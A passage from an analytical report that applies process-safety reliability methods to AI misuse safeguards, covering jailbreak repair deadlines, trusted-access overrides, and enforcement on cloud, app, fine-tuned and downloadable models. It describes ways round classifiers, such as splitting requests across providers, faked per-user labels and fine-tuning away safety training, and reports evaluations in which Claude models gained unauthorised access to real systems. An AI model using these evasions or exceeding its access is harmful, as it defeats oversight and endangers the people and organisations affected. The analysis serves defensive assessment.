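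For a credit of 10, the share of downtime can be at most 0.1:

D ÷ (60 + D) ≤ 0.1, so D ≤ 6.7 days.

The provider therefore has to find and fix the bypass in under a week. For a credit of 100, it would have about 14 and a half hours. More frequent testing alone cannot meet either deadline, because the 14-day repair already puts the classifier out of action 19% of the time.

The provider can also suspend the model as soon as it finds the bypass. Attackers can then misuse the model only during the 7.5 days before discovery. That is 11% of the 67.5 days the model is in service, which would support a credit of 9. An analyst would record the suspension as a removal of demands, since it does not repair the classifier. Suspension also means that honest users lose the model for 17% of the time, and in June they lost Fable 5 for 19 days.

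A provider could limit that disruption by withdrawing only the affected subject, much as Fable 5 initially sent most biology questions to a weaker model. The 26% figure is too high if few attackers know about the bypass. If only half of the attempts during the downtime use it, the figure falls to 13%. But news of a working jailbreak tends to spread, so the provider shouldn't count on the lower figure for long.

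These calculations apply only if someone acts on reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the address that SpaceXAI, then called xAI, gives for reporting such problems. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only reply was automatic. When a provider leaves a known bypass open, the PFD against people who have it stays close to 1.

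### After a change

Repairing one fault can create another, so American chemical plants have to review changes before making them. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* is the federal standard for preventing catastrophic releases. Washington State's matching rule, the Washington Administrative Code's *Management of change*, requires employers to have written procedures for every change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures except a "replacement in kind". Before a change, staff must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last, and who has to authorise it. They must also train the workers it affects.

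Retraining a classifier can change decisions on requests that nobody meant to affect, so unlike fitting an identical valve, it is not a replacement in kind. Replacing the model behind the classifier is an even larger change. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found that low-skill attackers got past its built-in safeguards in 98 to 100% of attempts. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked without modification. If DeepSeek had tested each new release against known attacks, it would have found that the jailbreak still worked before anyone else did.

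Changes also limit how long test results stay valid. Suppose a classifier passes 299 tests in June and the provider retrains it in July. The old results may still be informative, particularly if the new version is stricter, but they no longer justify the same confidence. Anthropic added a cyber classifier to Fable 5 at the start of July, narrowed the biology safeguards in August and released Fable 5.1 in September. Automated tests can keep up with that pace. Skilled human testing best simulates a determined attacker, but it can take hundreds of hours, so its results may go out of date before anyone can renew them.

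### Switching a safeguard off on purpose

Plants sometimes need an authorised person to switch off a safeguard so that equipment can be started up, tested or repaired. The US rule for offshore platforms, eCFR's *General platform operations*, allows crews to bypass a safety device only temporarily and only for these purposes. They may take only as many devices out of service as the job needs, must flag each one, and must monitor the process until the devices are back in service. They need the regulator's approval before they bypass certain emergency systems for start-up. If they bypass parts of the emergency shutdown system for maintenance, they must provide equivalent protection.

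IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, has similar rules. Elliott quotes them in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, a paper for Schneider Electric, which sells software for managing bypasses. A plant may keep running with a bypassed device only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. Operators need to know the maximum time a bypass may last, and locks or passwords must prevent unauthorised bypasses.

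A control's PFD should include the chance that someone has forgotten to remove an override. Bridges and Casarez give the example of a relief valve, which releases excess pressure, with a manual valve next to it that maintenance staff can close. Based on site data, the chance that someone has left the manual valve closed is between 0.01 and 0.04. A company therefore can't claim a PFD of 0.01 for the relief valve, however reliable the relief valve itself is.

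Mythos 5 and other trusted-access programmes are authorised overrides because they let selected organisations do defensive security work that Fable 5's classifiers would block. The plant requirements apply fairly well to these programmes.

| Plant requirement | Equivalent for trusted access |
|---|---|
| Approval | A named person approves each customer for a stated use |
| Records | A log of which classifiers are off, for whom and why |
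| Time limit | Access ends on a set date unless someone renews it |
| Compensating measures | Vetting, secure logins and review of stored traffic |

Time limits are the hardest to transfer. A plant's bypass ends when the repair does, whereas a penetration tester needs the exemption every working day. An expiry date would at least make the provider check whether the customer still does the same work and employs the same people. The provider should also test that access stops on that date, since an exemption that continues after its approval ends leaves the control disabled, like the manual valve that someone forgot to reopen.

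An analyst should treat trusted access as a separate scenario. Suppose 200 organisations are exempt from the classifiers and each has a 1% chance a year that a criminal takes over its account. The expected number of takeovers is two a year, and the analyst can't count the classifiers as protection against any of them. Only the compensating measures can reduce the harm, so they need their own proof tests.

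Developers normally run cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards that ship with a released model. This override lets them measure what the model can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Isolation from the internet was supposed to make it safe to run the models without safeguards, and Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it.

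Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a batch, and the company found the fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Trying to load an outside web page before each evaluation would probably have exposed the faulty isolation.

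## Enforcement on resold, fine-tuned and downloadable models

People reach AI models by several routes, and a safeguard can act only on the traffic that passes through it. A shut-off valve on a tank's pipeline inlet has the same limit. It can't stop petrol that a lorry delivers through a second inlet, so an analyst credits the valve only against overfills from the pipeline.

Anthropic's rule against unauthorised cyberattacks applies however people access Claude, including through authorised resellers and products that other businesses build on it. Nobody can download Claude's weights, but other developers attach similar rules to models that anyone can run on their own computer. The mechanisms for enforcing these rules differ between types of access, although the rules themselves are much the same.

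| Route | Classifier | Rate limit | Identity check | Ban | Who knows the end user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own service | Provider's | On each account | Covers the account holder | Closes the account | Provider |
| Cloud platform | Provider's, plus the platform's own detection | On the platform's customer | Covers the platform's customer, if anyone | Platform suspends its customer | The customer |
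| App built on the model | Provider's, plus any the business adds | On the business as a whole | Covers the business | Cuts off the whole business, unless it labels its users | The business |
| Downloaded weights | Only if the user installs one | The speed of the user's hardware | None while the model runs | None | Nobody |

A provider can operate all four mechanisms on its own service, but they may still depend on the customer's settings. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that OpenAI may temporarily revoke an organisation's access to the most capable cyber models when its suspicious traffic passes a threshold. For organisations with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual requests. If the reply is streamed, the block may come partway through. An assessor would need to test the service with and without zero data retention before crediting either configuration.

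### Cloud platforms

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to Claude and other companies' models through its Bedrock service. Anthropic says its policies for the Fable models also apply on cloud platforms and that its real-time classifiers apply to all traffic. But under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the technology that makes Claude available on Bedrock gives Anthropic no access to customers' content. Both statements can be true if the classifier runs inside the platform and Anthropic's staff never see the content it processes. In that case, blocking may work as well as it does on Anthropic's own service, but someone outside Anthropic has to investigate customers' accounts.

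AWS enforces usage rules on Bedrock. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days by default, searches it automatically for misuse, and may have its own staff read what a classifier flags. It does not share the stored text with the model's developer. When AWS finds a possible violation, it may email the account holder with questions, and it may suspend a customer who breaks the terms or does not answer. This process is a slow final element, and AWS gives no deadline for a reply.

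These arrangements also change quickly, so any claim about who investigates misuse on Bedrock needs a date. In an earlier version of the page, AWS described its detection as fully automated, with no human review. AWS's service terms of 1 September 2026, in a copy kept by ConductAtlas (2026), require customers of certain Anthropic models to consent to sending their content to Anthropic for abuse detection, which seems to conflict with the current page.

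Dividing the investigation among several companies weakens detectors that combine evidence. In the earlier example, thirteen questions, each three times as likely to come from an attacker, raised the odds from one in a million to better than even. An attacker who splits those questions as evenly as possible among Anthropic, AWS and Google asks each company at most five. Five questions raise the odds to only 243 in a million, so no company has grounds to act. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists spreading requests over several accounts among the known ways around classifiers. AWS protects its customers' privacy by not passing stored text to Anthropic, but this also makes it harder for anyone to link the thirteen questions.

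AWS keeps flagged traffic for most OpenAI models but not for the gpt-oss family, whose weights OpenAI has published. AWS gives no reason for the exception, but storing the traffic would arguably achieve little, since a customer who wanted to avoid scrutiny could download the same model and run it unobserved.

Written obligations pass down the supply chain more easily than safeguards do, because a business can accept terms like the following without installing anything. AWS's Responsible AI Policy forbids customers to "facilitate or allow others to use" its AI services for a list of harms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* says each model's seller may also impose its own licence. An older set of Anthropic terms for Claude on Bedrock required customers to use "reasonable efforts" to make their own users comply.

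### Apps whose users share an account

A company that builds a homework app on Claude may have 50,000 users, but all their requests reach Anthropic through the company's account. The classifier still checks each request and can block the reply. The other three mechanisms act on the company. A rate limit caps the company's total use, so one pupil could use up much of the allowance. An identity check verifies who runs the company but doesn't identify the app's users. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) quotes an analyst making this point about OpenAI's ID check for developers, which "focuses on individual organization verification".

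When an app's 50,000 users share one account, the provider can either ban them all or leave the account open and let an attacker continue. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says that warnings to API customers depend on violations across the customer's entire account. If each user has 20 conversations a month and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of those conversations, the app produces about 1,000 false flags a month. An attacker who adds 30 more flags changes the total by about as much as it varies by chance from month to month.

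The second choice is disruptive even for a much smaller group. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* describes a ban that locked the company Belo out of more than 60 accounts. Anthropic restored the accounts after 15 hours, and the ban was apparently a false positive.

A business can avoid this by attaching a label to each user's requests. In the homework app, the attacker's 30 flags then stand out, because the average user gets one false flag every 50 months. OpenAI may temporarily cut off a whole organisation for suspicious cyber activity if its requests lack these labels, but if they have them, it may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) shows that labels can also pass through a reseller. Vercel's gateway, which sits between apps and AI companies, can forward a label for each end user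 to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

But the labels are voluntary. OpenAI's *Safety checks* calls them "recommended but not required", and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* leaves the choice to the customer. Both companies advise businesses to scramble any personal details first, so the provider can recognise a returning user without learning who they are. OpenAI also warns that blocking a label works only if the business stops the blocked person from opening a new account, so the provider's ban depends on a sign-up process it does not control.

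The business also chooses the labels, and a dishonest one can use them to mislead the provider. The proxy networks that resell Claude to banned users could invent a new label for every request, and the provider would see what looked like thousands of users with one conversation each. An assessor should therefore credit labels only for customers whose labels somebody has checked.

### Fine-tuned models

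Some customers change the model itself by fine-tuning it, or training it further on their own examples. The Frontier Model Forum warns that targeted fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models with downloadable weights, five of which had extra defences against tampering. Every model lost its safeguards under at least one kind of modification while keeping most of its general ability. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests, each model's highest score was above 0.74. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results are a weaker guide to the largest models. Still, an analyst has no basis for counting a model's refusals as protection against someone who can retrain it.

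The protection that remains on a modified model depends on who runs it. If a customer fine-tunes a model that the provider still hosts, requests pass through the provider's systems. OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned versions of its models, and AWS has said that it may run classifiers on models that customers fine-tune through Bedrock.

Fine-tuning may weaken some of those classifiers. One that reads only the text of requests and replies does not depend on the model's weights, but a probe reads the model's activations, which fine-tuning can change. According to the Frontier Model Forum, probes typically need retraining for each version of a model, and a fine-tuned model is in effect a new version. A provider that uses a probe as its first stage would have to test it again on fine-tuned models before claiming the same credit.

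### Weights that anyone can download

Once people can download a model's weights, they can run the model without any of the provider's enforcement mechanisms. A classifier runs only if they install it, and they can remove it. There is no account for the developer to close, and the usage rule remains only as a licence term.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) makes an acceptable-use policy part of the licence and requires anyone who passes the model on to include a copy of the agreement. Meta may end the licence of a user who breaks the policy, and the user must then delete the model. But the model file keeps working after the licence ends, and a gang that has already broken the policy by writing ransomware has little reason to delete it. Meta would also have to learn of the breach, and its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* provides an email address for reporting violations.

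The licence may still deter a company that Meta could find and sue, but, like any written usage rule, it does not count as a protection layer.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover older models in its open Gemma family, reserve Google's right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but that legal right does not give Google a technical means of restricting use on a computer with no internet connection. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announces a newer generation under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that contains no acceptable-use policy.

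NVIDIA's *Open Model License Agreement* (2025) automatically ends a user's rights if they disable or weaken a guardrail in the model without a "substantially similar" replacement. The agreement gives NVIDIA no right to inspect users' systems and does not require users to report what they run, so NVIDIA may well never learn that someone has removed a guardrail. NVIDIA's newer *Open Model Agreement* (2026) omits the guardrail clause, has no acceptable-use policy and grants an irrevocable licence.

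Leaving dangerous material out of the training data can still give some protection after a model is downloaded, although a user with the right data could try to teach the model what is missing. The developer needs separate evidence for that protection, because tests of a classifier on the hosted version do not measure it.

### Claiming credit by route

A safety argument that quotes one figure for a model hides these differences. The overall probability of failure on demand (PFD) is an average over the routes, weighted by the share of misuse attempts that each receives:

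overall PFD = s₁ × PFD₁ + s₂ × PFD₂ + …

Suppose a developer faces 1,000 attempts a year. Its own service receives 600 and has a PFD of 0.01, a cloud platform receives 300 and has a PFD of 0.02, and apps receive 100 and have a PFD of 0.1. The PFD is higher for apps because bans there rarely stop someone who keeps trying. About 22 attempts succeed, which gives an overall credit of about 45. If attackers then learn that apps are easier and send 600 attempts through them, 300 through the developer's service and 100 through the cloud platform, about 65 succeed. The overall credit falls to about 15, although the PFD of each route is unchanged.

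The shares therefore need justification as much as the PFDs. Past traffic is a reasonable guide to the shares for people who ask once on whatever service they already use. For attackers who compare routes, a developer should claim only the credit of the weakest route those attackers can reach. If the developer has also published the weights, that credit is 1, meaning no risk reduction, for anyone with suitable hardware, however good the classifier on the hosted version is.

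### When a contract requires a classifier

Developers can also oblige businesses to run safeguards of their own. Suppose a contract requires every app to screen its users' requests with a classifier that has a PFD of 0.05. If 80% of the businesses run it and the rest don't, and attempts are spread evenly, the PFD is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24,

a credit of about 4 instead of 20. To reach a credit of 10, about 95% of the businesses would have to comply. An attacker who found one of the others would still face no classifier.

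Until someone checks, the developer knows only that the businesses have promised to run the classifier. The promise is a procedure, like a lease that requires a tenant to maintain the shut-off on a storage tank. However well engineered the shut-off is, the landlord cannot credit it without evidence that the tenant has installed it and keeps it working. A signed promise does not provide auditability, which is one of the seven attributes a protection layer needs.

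Developers could probably obtain this evidence. Businesses that depend on a model have more to lose than an anonymous attacker, since OpenAI may cut off an organisation after repeated violations. A developer with thousands of business customers could pick 59 at random and send test requests through their apps. If all 59 ran the required classifier, the developer could be 95% confident that at least 95% of its customers did. The developer would have to distinguish blocks by the app's classifier from refusals by the model itself, for example by checking the classifier's log. Contracts could also require businesses to supply these logs continuously, and the developer could suspend access if the logs stopped arriving.

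A developer can go further by running the detector itself, as Anthropic does under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Equivalent controls are planned for customers on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Anthropic then does not have to rely on a customer's word that a detector is running, but the customer's response to flags still needs testing. Anthropic could plant test flags, including some at weekends, and record how often the customer responded in time. A bank that responded in time to 90 of 100 test flags would meet the standard that Bridges and Casarez set for crediting a plant operator with a PFD of 0.1.

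Audits like these work only if the developer can identify the customer and cut off their access. A company that openly builds products on downloaded weights could agree to an audit, but the developer has no way to request one from someone who copied the weights anonymously.
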